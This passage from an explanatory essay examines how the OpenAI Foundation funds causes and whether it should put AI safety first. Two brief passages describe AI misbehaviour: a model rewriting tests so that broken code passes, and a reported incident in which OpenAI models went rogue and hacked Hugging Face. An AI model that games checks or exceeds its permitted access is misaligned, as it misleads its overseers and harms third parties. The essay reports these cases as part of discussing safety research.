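# Should the OpenAI Foundation put AI safety ahead of other causes?

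## The OpenAI Foundation, its purpose and its money

The OpenAI Foundation is the American charity that controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as OpenAI, a nonprofit research laboratory, and took its present name in October 2025, when OpenAI finished reorganizing its business as a for-profit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation appoints that corporation's board and received about 26 percent of its stock. At the end of 2025, the Foundation's interests in the company were worth about $167 billion, more than the assets of any other charity in the United States.

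The OpenAI Foundation's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. People who accept that purpose still disagree about how the Foundation should spend its money. Some think most of it should go to keeping advanced AI from doing severe harm. Others want it to fund disease research, support for community groups and workers, or wider access to AI tools. Some hold that OpenAI Group should pay for safety out of its own budget, leaving the Foundation's money for other causes.

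Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of valuable work. A plausible example would be a single system that could keep a firm's accounts, write its software and negotiate with its suppliers without anyone directing each step. Alignment research is technical work to make AI systems pursue what people intend. For example, a programmer might ask a model to make a broken program pass its tests, and the model might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Alignment researchers try to find out why training produced that behavior, how to catch it and how to train it away. AI governance research concerns the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. A governance researcher might work out how two governments could each check that the other's companies are keeping to an agreed limit on training very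 large models. "AI safety" covers both kinds of research where they aim to prevent severe harm, together with independent testing of models. Many people use the phrase more loosely, for harms of any size.

### From laboratory to foundation

When it launched in December 2015, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to "advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity", without needing to earn a return. Its backers, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Reid Hoffman, committed $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) later reported receiving much less, with $137 million in cash donations plus computing credits and discounts.

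Donations on that scale could not pay for the computers OpenAI needed. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, and it set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could earn profits up to a cap, and any profits above it would go to the nonprofit. So the nonprofit stood to gain a great deal, but only if OpenAI was spectacularly successful. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit had an equity stake of about 2 percent, a figure based on press reports from 2023, and a right to all profits above the caps. Not For Private Gain is a campaign against the later restructuring, and its leaders include a former OpenAI employee.

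By 2024 investors wanted ordinary shares. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that $6.6 billion of new funding would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured. On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public mission alongside shareholders' returns. This corporation would have run OpenAI, and the nonprofit would no longer have controlled it. The nonprofit would have become a rich charity with shares in the company and its own staff, pursuing "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science."

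Much of the present argument goes back to that line. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who had left OpenAI for its rival Anthropic earlier that year, called these initiatives "much less ambitious" than the original mission, The Decoder (2024) reported. He wanted the nonprofit to support AI governance projects, safety and alignment research, and efforts to soften AI's effects on the job market, so even this early objection did not ask for safety alone.

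American charities answer to state attorneys general. OpenAI answers to those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, and both examined the plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's first proposal as one that would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the business. OpenAI dropped that part on 5 May 2025, announcing that the nonprofit would keep control and also become a large shareholder, and that the profit caps would go (OpenAI, 2025). Altman, the chief executive, told employees in a letter that caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many competitors. The reversal concerned control of the business rather than the nonprofit's giving, for which the letter still looked to "areas like health, education,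 public services, and scientific discovery."

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalization that swapped the old profit rights for ordinary stock. The Foundation received 26 percent, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Bret Taylor (2025) valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion and named health and "AI resilience", a broad program against AI's risks, as the first two areas the Foundation would fund.

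### The wording of the purpose

A charity's founding documents state its charitable purpose, which is the aim its assets must legally serve. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's Articles of Incorporation, which state that its purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and not to advance "the private gain of any person." Neither safety nor health appears in that purpose. How tightly those words bind the board is a separate legal question.

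Earlier descriptions of the mission did mention safety. In the tax returns Gioino collected, OpenAI said from 2016 to 2020 that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to spread the benefits widely. The 2022 and 2023 returns gave the aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity". The 2024 return has only the short sentence. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University who first noticed the change, argues that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. The founding announcement has a similar gap. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced it on the day, including the hope that AI will be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits the word "safely".

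The mission line on a tax return is the filer's own summary, so the change in wording shows how OpenAI chose to describe itself to the public but does not amend its legal purpose. The short sentence was also not new in 2024. OpenAI dates it to 2019, and it already appears in the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles.

The Charter adds some detail to this purpose. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." (A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in someone else's interest.) It makes four sets of commitments.

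- On broadly distributed benefits, OpenAI undertakes to use its influence so that AGI "is used for the benefit of all", and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power."
- On long-term safety, it commits to "doing the research required to make AGI safe" and to getting others to adopt that research. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project."
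- On technical leadership, it argues that it must work at the frontier of AI, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient."
- On cooperation, it commits to "providing public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI."

People who want the Foundation to put safety first can cite the Charter's second item, and those who want wider access can cite its first. The Charter has no item on disease research, so supporters of that cause have to rely on its general language about benefit. But OpenAI wrote the Charter for a laboratory that builds AI, before the nonprofit had a fortune to give away. The Charter is therefore a poor guide to dividing a grant budget, though it is decent evidence of how the founders understood the mission. In its October 2025 agreement with California, OpenAI accepted that OpenAI Group must publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry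 out the mission (California Attorney General, 2025). That requirement applies to the company and doesn't cover the Foundation's grants.

A newer statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), does mention the Foundation's money. It lists five principles for OpenAI and leaves out the pledge to stop and assist a rival. Under the heading of resilience, Altman promises to make "significant use of our Foundation’s resources" against the new risks that AI brings. Altman is the company's chief executive but also sits on the charity's board. That makes a promise about the charity's funds less strange, though it also makes the separation between the two bodies less clear.

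### Grants and control

The Foundation can pursue its purpose by giving money away and by using its power over OpenAI Group. Someone who believes that safety matters most could therefore still want the grants to go to medicine, because they think control of the company would do more for safety than grants would.

On paper, the Foundation has considerable power over the company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it appoints every member of OpenAI Group's board and can replace directors at any time. The California agreement attaches this power to a special class of shares, Class N, and requires the Foundation's written consent before the company changes its mission or sells its main assets. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation's board can stop a model's release.

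One limit on the Foundation's control is that other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. A more serious limit is that the two boards consist mostly of the same people. At the recapitalization, Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee, was the only director who sat on just the Foundation's board, and a second was due to do so within a year. The Foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to its board in September 2026.

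Because control comes with the Class N shares, the Foundation could apparently sell ordinary stock to pay for grants and keep appointing the company's board. Selling would still weaken its control somewhat. Not For Private Gain notes that the 26 percent stake makes it harder for other shareholders to vote a director out. Assuming every share carries one vote and everyone votes, a two-thirds majority against the Foundation's wishes now requires about 90 percent of the other shares. If the Foundation cut its stake to 10 percent, it would require about 74 percent of them.

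The Foundation is also entitled to resources that are hard to buy. The California agreement requires OpenAI Group to give it, free of charge, the staff, research and AI models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Few other funders of alignment research could offer similar resources.

### Wealth on paper

The best figures come from a tax filing that The New York Times reported on 1 December 2026, in an article quoted at length in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. The total of about $167 billion is more than the net assets of Harvard University, and more than those of the country's two biggest private foundations,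 the Lilly Endowment and the Gates Foundation. The newspaper added that the total had almost certainly risen during 2026, along with OpenAI's valuation.

Little of this is cash. The equity is stock in a single company, and the Foundation must sell it or draw dividends from it to get money to spend. The share rights become stock only if OpenAI's share price passes a set level.

Those rights appear to be the warrant that the Foundation received in the recapitalization, a contract that lets it acquire shares later on fixed terms. OpenAI says the Foundation will get additional stock if the share price is more than ten times higher after fifteen years, and the amount will increase with the price above that mark. A 26 percent stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would make it worth about $5 trillion, even before counting any new shares. The $26.8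 billion is therefore an estimate of the warrant's value today, and the warrant may end up worth nothing.

Critics complained in November 2025 that OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the warrant could bring, so outsiders could not tell whether it made up for the above-cap profits the nonprofit surrendered. Not For Private Gain also warns that rewarding very fast growth gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed when caution would serve the public better. The second complaint seems more important here, because the same board decides on both grants and model releases.

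Even without the warrant, the Foundation's budget for every cause depends on how well OpenAI does. Taylor presents this as a merit of the design, because the charity can give more when the company does better. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations, wants the Foundation to spread its assets in case AI valuations collapse. The dependence is also awkward for safety work, because money for slowing down or checking AI development would come from the commercial success of one of its leading developers.

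### No minimum payout

American tax law divides charities into private foundations and public charities. Private foundations, which include most large grantmakers, must pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity despite its name, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy explains, so the rule does not apply to it.

Some commentators speculated that the recapitalization had turned the OpenAI Foundation into a private foundation. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 is on the form for charities other than private foundations, but it covers a year before the recapitalization, so it doesn't settle the question. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, the legal scholar Ellen Aprill concludes that the organization still qualifies as a public charity.

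A 5 percent rule applied to $167 billion would require roughly $8.4 billion in grants a year. The Foundation gave about $41 million in 2025, about 0.5 percent of that, though it received its stock only at the end of October. With no required percentage, the board chooses how fast to give as well as which causes to fund. For anyone who expects AGI soon, the pace may matter as much as the choice of cause, since money that stays in OpenAI stock until AGI arrives cannot pay for preparing for it. Announcing the recapitalization, Taylor cited as one benefit that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives."

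## What the Foundation has pledged and granted so far

The OpenAI Foundation's giving has grown quickly from a very low base. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year the for-profit arm began, according to Beaty (2026) in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*, an Associated Press report. It gave away $7.6 million in 2024. In 2025 it gave $41 million to more than 200 organizations, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its larger commitments all date from 2026, and much of that money has been pledged but not yet granted.

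A pledge is a statement of intent, and the board can later change the amount or the recipients. Once the board approves a grant, a particular organization can expect a particular sum, though the money may arrive over several years. The Foundation's announcements mostly concern pledges and approvals and rarely give the amount paid.

The Foundation made its largest pledge in October 2025, promising $25 billion for two programs. One aims to cure diseases. The other, AI resilience, covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the behavior of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Beaty points out that the Foundation set no deadline. The pledge is about 15 percent of the value of the Foundation's interests in OpenAI at the end of 2025.

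The Foundation made its second big pledge on 24 March 2026. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor wrote that it "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the following year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. That includes early money toward the $25 billion pledged in October, so adding the two figures would count some of it twice. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take more than 25 years, because the money for jobs and community programs doesn't count toward it. Either the Foundation plans to give much faster later, or the October pledge describes spending over decades.

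### The programs and the people who run them

Jacob Trefethen leads the life sciences program. He came from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, but his work there was in science and health, where he oversaw more than $500 million in grants. In April 2026, he announced in *AI for Alzheimer's* that the Foundation was finalizing more than $100 million in grants to six research institutions. One collaborator, the Arc Institute, grows small models of brain tissue and exposes them to different combinations of risk factors to work out what drives Alzheimer's. Another, the Institute for Protein Design in Seattle, uses AI to design candidate drugs. The program also supports tests of cheap off-patent treatments that companies have little reason to pay for.

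*Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced a second science program on 15 September, with more than $125 million for datasets that any researcher can use. One grantee, OpenADMET, will collect data on how the body absorbs and distributes drug candidates. Another, CTD Commons, will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs, which companies usually keep private.

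Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs AI resilience. In early June he wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was "working to finalize more than $130 million in grants" and would share them publicly soon. He described four areas of work but gave no amount for any of them. Model safety, the area closest to AI safety in the strict sense, includes independent evaluation of models and alignment research.

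The jobs program has the largest single figure. Quartz (2026) reported a pledge of $250 million in late May, and *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, the Foundation's announcement by Siddarth and Zaremba, commits "an initial $250M" to grants, partnerships and direct work. The program aims to measure how AI affects wages and employment, help workers through disruption, and test ways of sharing the gains, such as public wealth funds. The Foundation expected to announce the first initiatives later in 2026. The announcement does not set a period for spending the money or name a head for the program.

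The Foundation began with community grants, launching the People-First AI Fund in September 2025 with $50 million for American nonprofits. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the first $40.5 million went to 208 organizations that December. That was nearly all of the $41 million the Foundation gave in 2025, so almost none of its grant money that year went to AI safety. The Associated Press (2025) found that recipients could spend the money as they liked and that few specialized in technology. The remaining $9.5 million followed in spring 2026. Five of the six recipients the Foundation described work on health, including Dollar For, which helps poorer patients get their hospital bills forgiven.

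On 1 October 2026 the Foundation announced a second round of $50 million for 163 nonprofits, including legal aid offices, arts groups and local newsrooms. The average grant is about $307,000. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says the recipients may use any company's AI tools, or none.

Anna Makanju, formerly OpenAI's vice president of global impact, heads a newer program called AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy. She opened it with a $100 million commitment to the Common Health Coalition, an American network of health organizations. The coalition will use AI to find patients who have dropped out of care, and its first goal is to double hepatitis C cure rates in four states. In October, Makanju's program joined the Rockefeller Foundation in Cities Deliver, a $50 million effort offering grants of $500,000 to $2 million to nonprofits that help city governments use AI.

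All these programs rely on a small staff. In March Taylor was still looking for an executive director. By August the OpenAI Foundation was advertising more than 20 jobs, including a head for the Alzheimer's work, a head of grant operations, and chiefs of staff for both AI resilience and life sciences.

### Pledges and grants in order of date

This table shows the stages that the Foundation or the press had reported by the date shown, unless a row has a later date. A pledge may have become approved grants since then.

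| Date | Purpose | Amount | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | People-First AI Fund, first round | $50 million | Pledged; $40.5 million awarded in December 2025 and $9.5 million in spring 2026 | OpenAI Foundation |
| October 2025 | Curing diseases and AI resilience | $25 billion | Pledged, with no deadline | Beaty |
| Whole of 2025 | All causes | About $41 million | Granted | EconoTimes |
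| 24 March 2026 | All programs | At least $1 billion within a year | Pledged; overlaps with the $25 billion | Taylor |
| April 2026 | AI for Alzheimer's | More than $100 million | Close to final | Trefethen |
| Late May 2026 | Jobs and the economy | $250 million at first | Pledged | Siddarth and Zaremba |
| Early June 2026 | AI resilience | More than $130 million | Close to final | Zaremba |
| By August 2026 | Common Health Coalition | $100 million | Pledged to a named recipient | Makanju |
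| 15 September 2026 | Public Data for Health | More than $125 million | Grants announced | Mahajan and Trefethen |
| 1 October 2026 | People-First AI Fund, second round | $50 million | Awarded | OpenAI Foundation |
| 14 October 2026 | Cities Deliver | $50 million, jointly with the Rockefeller Foundation | Open to applicants until 29 November | Rockefeller Foundation |

On 4 December 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarizing New York Times coverage of the Foundation's tax filing, reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and had already paid out several hundred million dollars. Another Chinese outlet, 钛媒体, attributes the $1 billion to the filing itself in *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. That can hardly be right, since the filing covers 2025 and the eight months fall in 2026. The number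 more likely came from the newspaper's own reporting or from the Foundation's spokesperson.

The program announcements do not give this total. The Foundation came closest to confirming it in its summer recruiting notice, where it described itself as "well on our way" to the $1 billion. The report is therefore plausible. If it is correct, the Foundation reached its March target about four months early, at least in approvals.

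### Each program's share

The sums announced for particular programs total about $805 million. This leaves out the two general pledges, because including them would count the same money twice, and Cities Deliver, because its $50 million is a joint figure. It also leaves out two smaller efforts, one on voice technology and one on weather forecasts for farmers in poorer countries. OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* describes the forecasting work. Where the Foundation announced "more than" an amount, the total uses that amount.

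| Program | Sum | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million | $250 million | 31% |
| Life sciences | $100 million + $125 million | $225 million | 28% |
| Communities and civil society | $50 million + $50 million + $100 million | $200 million | 25% |
| AI resilience | $130 million | $130 million | 16% |
| All programs | | $805 million | 100% |

These shares depend heavily on how one sorts the grants. The Common Health Coalition's $100 million comes from the civil society program but pays for health care. Counting it as health raises that cause's share to 40 percent and cuts the share for communities to 12 percent. The jobs money is even harder to classify. Zaremba describes AI's economic effects as part of the broader resilience agenda, though the Foundation handles them separately because of their scale. AI resilience's share is 47 percent if it includes the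 jobs program, as his description suggests, and 23 percent if only grants are counted, which leaves out the jobs pledge.

These figures don't show how much went to AI safety. Model safety is one of four areas within AI resilience, which received $130 million, so its share is at most 16 percent of the total. An even split among the four would give it about $33 million, or 4 percent, but there is no evidence that the Foundation divided the money evenly.

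The board has reportedly approved $1 billion, while the program sums announced since March 2026, excluding the first People-First round, total $755 million. If the approvals include all $755 million, the other $245 million or so went to work not counted in those sums. Some of it presumably paid for Cities Deliver, voice technology and weather forecasts. AI resilience's share of the $1 billion would be about 13 percent if it received none of the $245 million and about 38 percent if it received all of it. The range would be wider if the board had not yet approved most of the jobs money.

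### What the totals reveal about priorities

The figures show that the Foundation is not mainly an AI safety fund, which fits its stated plans. In March, Taylor described two aims: using AI to solve hard problems and preparing society for the challenges AI brings. He did not rank them, but his note discusses curing diseases first and in the most detail.

The exact shares aren't a reliable ranking, though. The Foundation launched its programs one at a time, so a program that starts in April will have more to announce by autumn than one that starts in June. Medical research also has large institutions that can take $17 million each and begin work, and experiments with patients and laboratory animals are expensive. A much smaller sum could matter more in a field with fewer researchers. Grant totals also leave out whatever the board does for safety through its control of OpenAI.

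The division of the $25 billion pledge would be better evidence of the Foundation's priorities, because the pledge is about thirty times the sum of the program announcements and covers only two causes. So far, the life sciences and AI resilience announcements total $355 million, or 1.4 percent of the pledge, with 63 percent going to life sciences and 37 percent to AI resilience. But two rounds of science grants and one round of resilience grants are a weak basis for predicting how the Foundation will divide the other $24.6 billion.

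### What the Foundation has not published

The Foundation has not published a split of the $25 billion between curing diseases and AI resilience. Its home page describes the money as a commitment "across two programs", and Zaremba's essay repeats the total without dividing it. The pledge would allow $20 billion for curing diseases and $5 billion for AI resilience, or the reverse. Even a published split would not show how much of the resilience money was for model safety, or how much of that was for alignment research or independent testing.

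There is a similar gap for the grants already under way. Trefethen named several of the Alzheimer's collaborators when he announced that program, and the Foundation published a full list of the 163 community groups. Zaremba promised details of the first resilience grants in June, but in early November none of the ten latest items on the Foundation's news page was a list of AI resilience grantees. The summer recruiting notice mentioned support for detecting new biological threats, which suggests that some biosecurity grants had gone ahead. It also mentioned Alzheimer's, access to medical advances and civil society, but no current work on model safety. A recruiting notice is weak evidence, and the omission may mean only that those grants weren't ready to announce.

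Payments are just as hard to trace. The December reports give a single figure for all programs, "several hundred million" dollars, so nobody outside the Foundation can tell how much has reached safety researchers. The Foundation's tax filing for 2026 should list its American grantees and the amount each received. But the 2025 filing became public only in December 2026, and on the same schedule the 2026 filing would appear in late 2027.

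## The case for putting AI safety first

The case for putting safety first grew out of the fight over OpenAI's restructuring. Its advocates made it in pieces, in podcasts, blog posts and open letters, but the pieces fit together into one argument:

1. AGI can benefit all of humanity only if it does not cause a catastrophe.
2. The work that would prevent a catastrophe has few other funders.
3. There is little time left to do that work.
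4. Therefore a charity whose purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity should fund that work first.

The first premise is that all the good uses of AGI, including medicine, depend on safety. If advanced AI escaped human control and killed most people, a cure for Alzheimer's found the year before would be worth very little. But AGI could do a great deal of good even if Alzheimer's remained uncured.

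The second premise is that AI safety has few other sources of funding. Governments and drug companies already spend heavily on disease, and patients will pay for a treatment that works. Nobody can buy personal protection from an AI catastrophe, so there is no comparable market for safety. AI companies pay for some safety research, but they have a commercial reason to avoid findings that would delay a product. The rest of the money would have to come from philanthropists, and the argument assumes that few of them are interested.

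Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, raised the problem of timing in a 2024 interview with Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles. The nonprofit then seemed likely to receive OpenAI shares that it could not sell for years. Wiblin argued that by the time it could sell them, AI would have matured, and so many other people would be trying to influence it that the nonprofit's money would be "a drop in the bucket". He thought accepting only locked-up shares would be almost negligent.

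The legal wording also gives the advocates some support. The nonprofit's 2020 certificate of incorporation went beyond the single sentence people usually quote as its purpose. Wiblin read it out in a later episode, *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025). The certificate allows the nonprofit to support efforts to "safely develop and distribute such technology and its associated benefits", and gives "educational, economic, and safety policy research" as examples. It names safety but not medicine. However, under this clause the nonprofit "may" support such efforts, and safety policy is listed alongside education and economics, so the clause permits safety grants without ranking them first.

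### Reactions to the 2024 plan

Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have given up control of the company and done charitable work in health care, education and science. Jan Leike, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote, "Not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI." The Decoder also reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, disliked the choice of causes and worried that a rich charity would give the business too much leeway to become a "normal company". He wanted the original mission to govern product decisions, including safety measures. His worry about leeway would apply even to a charity that gave all its money to safety research, if people accepted the grants as a substitute for restraint by the company.

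In February 2025, 80,000 Hours called the proposed new purpose "vague and barely related" in its summary of *Emergency pod* (2025), a second interview with Chan Loui. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who helped write Not For Private Gain's statement on the restructuring, noticed that the plan did not mention AI safety. He thought it described an ordinary corporate foundation that would do useful things with little connection to AGI.

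Chan Loui told Wiblin that the nonprofit had always mattered less for its grants than for its position "in the middle of a corporation that is doing this work", which money could hardly replace. Wiblin doubted that even hundreds of billions of dollars in grants would buy as much influence over AGI. But the nonprofit's board had dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and then had to take him back, a sign that it no longer controlled the company in practice. 80,000 Hours suggested that the best fallback might be to bargain for as much money as possible and spend it on AI safety.

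This argument treats safety grants as the second-best option for a nonprofit that has lost control of the company. The 2025 settlement left the Foundation with more power than that, at least formally. However, the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), published by critics of the company, reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If that overlap makes them reluctant to restrain the company, outside safety research becomes more important, but the same directors control the grant budget.

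Whitmer raised this problem in November 2025, when he asked whether the nonprofit would feel free to fund research that would cause "a commercial hit" to the company. He thought the money would be a huge help to AI safety if it did, and that the grants would probably still do some good if it didn't. Not For Private Gain warned that OpenAI might avoid technical work that exposed risks in its own models and favor job training that taught people to use ChatGPT. So the fallback is most needed, and least reliable, when the board has stopped standing up to the company. Letting outside experts choose the safety grants would reduce the problem, though the board would still set the budget for them.

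With those reservations, both Whitmer and Not For Private Gain welcomed the $25 billion pledge of October 2025 as closer to the Foundation's purpose than the 2024 plan, because half of the pledge's description concerned AI resilience. Whitmer called it "a floor, not a ceiling" and hoped the Foundation would add more. Wiblin thought resilience clearly belonged, but he found medical research "a little bit of an odd fit" unless it used AI. Some of the Foundation's later science grants do use AI, such as one for designing drugs, but its tests of cheap off-patent treatments fit less easily.

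### Mowshowitz on health and resilience

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gave a harsher verdict in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025). The theft in the title refers to the nonprofit's loss of its old profit rights. The post also discusses what the nonprofit should do with the wealth it kept.

He called curing diseases "a generally worthy cause that is highly off mission." He was happy to see somebody fund it but didn't think doing so now would advance OpenAI's mission. He expected the health program to begin by developing and spreading AI tools for medicine, and he expected much of the benefit to return to OpenAI, along with some good publicity.

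Whether health is off mission depends on what "ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity" requires. Mowshowitz takes it to mean getting humanity safely through the arrival of AGI, which he sums up elsewhere in the post as "not dying". The Foundation takes it to also include delivering the benefits. Mowshowitz mostly asserts his reading, so readers who don't already share it have little reason to adopt it.

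Mowshowitz also criticized the pledge's other half, AI resilience, which was supposed to concern safety. Assuming that it would get about $12 billion, he thought the Foundation was focusing far too much on projects that were worth doing but unlikely to decide how AGI turns out. Altman had said that resilience included technical safety, economic impact, cybersecurity "and much more", which Mowshowitz called "infinitely broad". In his view, the money could go to some of "the most important charitable initiatives in the world", or it could pay for OpenAI subscriptions at ordinary nonprofits. He guessed that most of it would go to everyday harms and little to the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He wrote that anyone who expects general resilience to take care of those dangers has "no plan".

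This criticism is more useful than the complaint about health because it doesn't depend on a disputed reading of the foundation's purpose. It also shows that safety advocates can learn little from a program's name. For example, a bank that buys better security software becomes more resilient, but nobody learns from the purchase how to make an AI system do what people intend.

A year later, his complaint about breadth still holds because the Foundation has not published a breakdown of the resilience money. His prediction that the nonprofit would act largely as a customer of OpenAI looks weaker. The latest community grants don't require OpenAI's products, and while OpenAI may well train models on the science program's public data, its rivals may too.

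Mowshowitz accepted that $25 billion could make a real difference "if the money actually gets spent in short order", but thought it would matter much less if the Foundation treated it as an endowment. But he considered the nonprofit's new powers over the company more important than its share of the profits, provided that the powers lasted and the board used them wisely.

### What the advocates would fund

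Leike's list included research, governance and help with AI's effects on jobs. Help with jobs falls outside AI safety in the strict sense, so a Foundation that followed his advice would still run something like its present jobs program. Wiblin also went beyond technical research and governance, and wanted the Foundation to study how to "integrate AGI and eventually superintelligence into society". Mowshowitz was the strictest of the three, since he put technical safety well above general resilience.

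They would presumably all fund outside scrutiny of AI companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had gone rogue and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). OpenAI could easily have paid for such an investigation, but the public would have had less reason to trust the results. Foundation money raises the same problem to a lesser degree, since the Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock. A grant that guaranteed several years of funding in advance, whatever the investigators found, would help.

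Alignment research has less of this problem. If a researcher finds a training method that stops models from cheating on their tests, other laboratories can try it themselves, so it matters little who paid for the research. The Foundation's free access to OpenAI's models and staff would also help, since an academic group studying how a leading model learns to deceive would need both.

Wiblin pointed out that private grants cannot pay for much of the work on AI governance, because it can happen only inside governments. A foundation can pay researchers to draft a law or design a way to check that companies obey it, but civil servants have to enforce it.

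Not For Private Gain also asked the Foundation to provide full-time employees and outside experts for its Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a model's release. In November 2025 the committee consisted of four part-time directors with no permanent staff. Fifty specialists at $500,000 a year each would cost $25 million a year, half of what the Foundation just gave community groups in one round of grants. For someone who believes that control matters more than grants, this may be the best value for money of the options listed, although it wouldn't count as a grant.

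### Why the danger is not enough

Even if everything depends on avoiding a catastrophe, the case for putting safety first also requires that the danger be reasonably likely and that money be able to reduce it. People disagree widely about both. Necessity alone is not enough, because plenty of things are necessary for AGI to benefit everyone. For example, no large nuclear war can happen beforehand, yet hardly anyone concludes that the OpenAI Foundation should put nuclear disarmament first. An advocate could fairly reply that disarmament has nothing to do with AI, but that reply also relies on more than necessity.

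Even if the danger is likely and preventable, the case still depends on the second premise. Suppose the Foundation has $10 million for either an alignment laboratory or a drug trial. Nobody else will pay for the trial, but there is a 90 percent chance that another donor would pay for the laboratory if the Foundation didn't. There is then only a 10 percent chance that the laboratory's existence depends on the Foundation's grant, so the laboratory has to be worth more than ten times as much as the trial to be the better choice. If the chance of another donor were 20 percent, it would only have to be worth more than 1.25 times as much.

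That calculation slightly understates the case for funding safety. The other donor would still have $10 million, and if they cared about safety they would probably spend it on the next project on their list. In effect the Foundation would be paying for that next project, and very little would be lost if it were nearly as good as the laboratory. The second premise should therefore be that good safety projects are going unfunded. The number of donors in the field doesn't determine whether that is true.

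In the same 2024 interview in which he called for urgent spending, Wiblin questioned how much difference extra money would make on top of the billions that donors were already deploying. He said foundations had found it hard to give more than a few billion dollars to useful projects outside the AI companies, and that a field like AI governance can grow only so fast. He was comparing grants with control of OpenAI, so he wasn't arguing against safety grants. But the point is awkward for an advocate of safety spending, because it suggests that the field may be short of people and projects rather than money.

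The supply of money has also changed since then. Stan reported in September 2026 that the next wave of safety funding depended on the stock market listings of two AI companies. By late November one of them, Anthropic, had gone public (Chen, 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also promised 5 percent of its shares, worth about $48 billion, to a public benefit fund. The fund's name does not commit it to spending anything on safety, but advocates can no longer assume that the OpenAI Foundation is the only new source of money on this scale.

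These fortunes could also shrink together. Chen suspects that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the field's main donors, are heavily exposed to AI, as the staff of AI companies obviously are. The OpenAI Foundation is exposed too, so it would be a poor reserve for the field in a crash. One commenter on Chen's notes saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI companies' value or revenue would fall by 80 percent within two years. Another thought such a fall might not matter much, because safety funding would be less useful if AI had stalled. That seems right for emergency work but less so for slow research, which could use the extra years if it still had the money.

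If AGI is two years away, the Foundation should spend quickly, but a ten-year research program would come too late to help. The best options would be to fund existing teams that could expand at once and to use the Foundation's own power over model releases. A short deadline also affects when the Foundation should fund safety more than how much of its money safety should get. It could fund safety this year and medicine later without ever giving safety the larger share.

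### Three meanings of "first"

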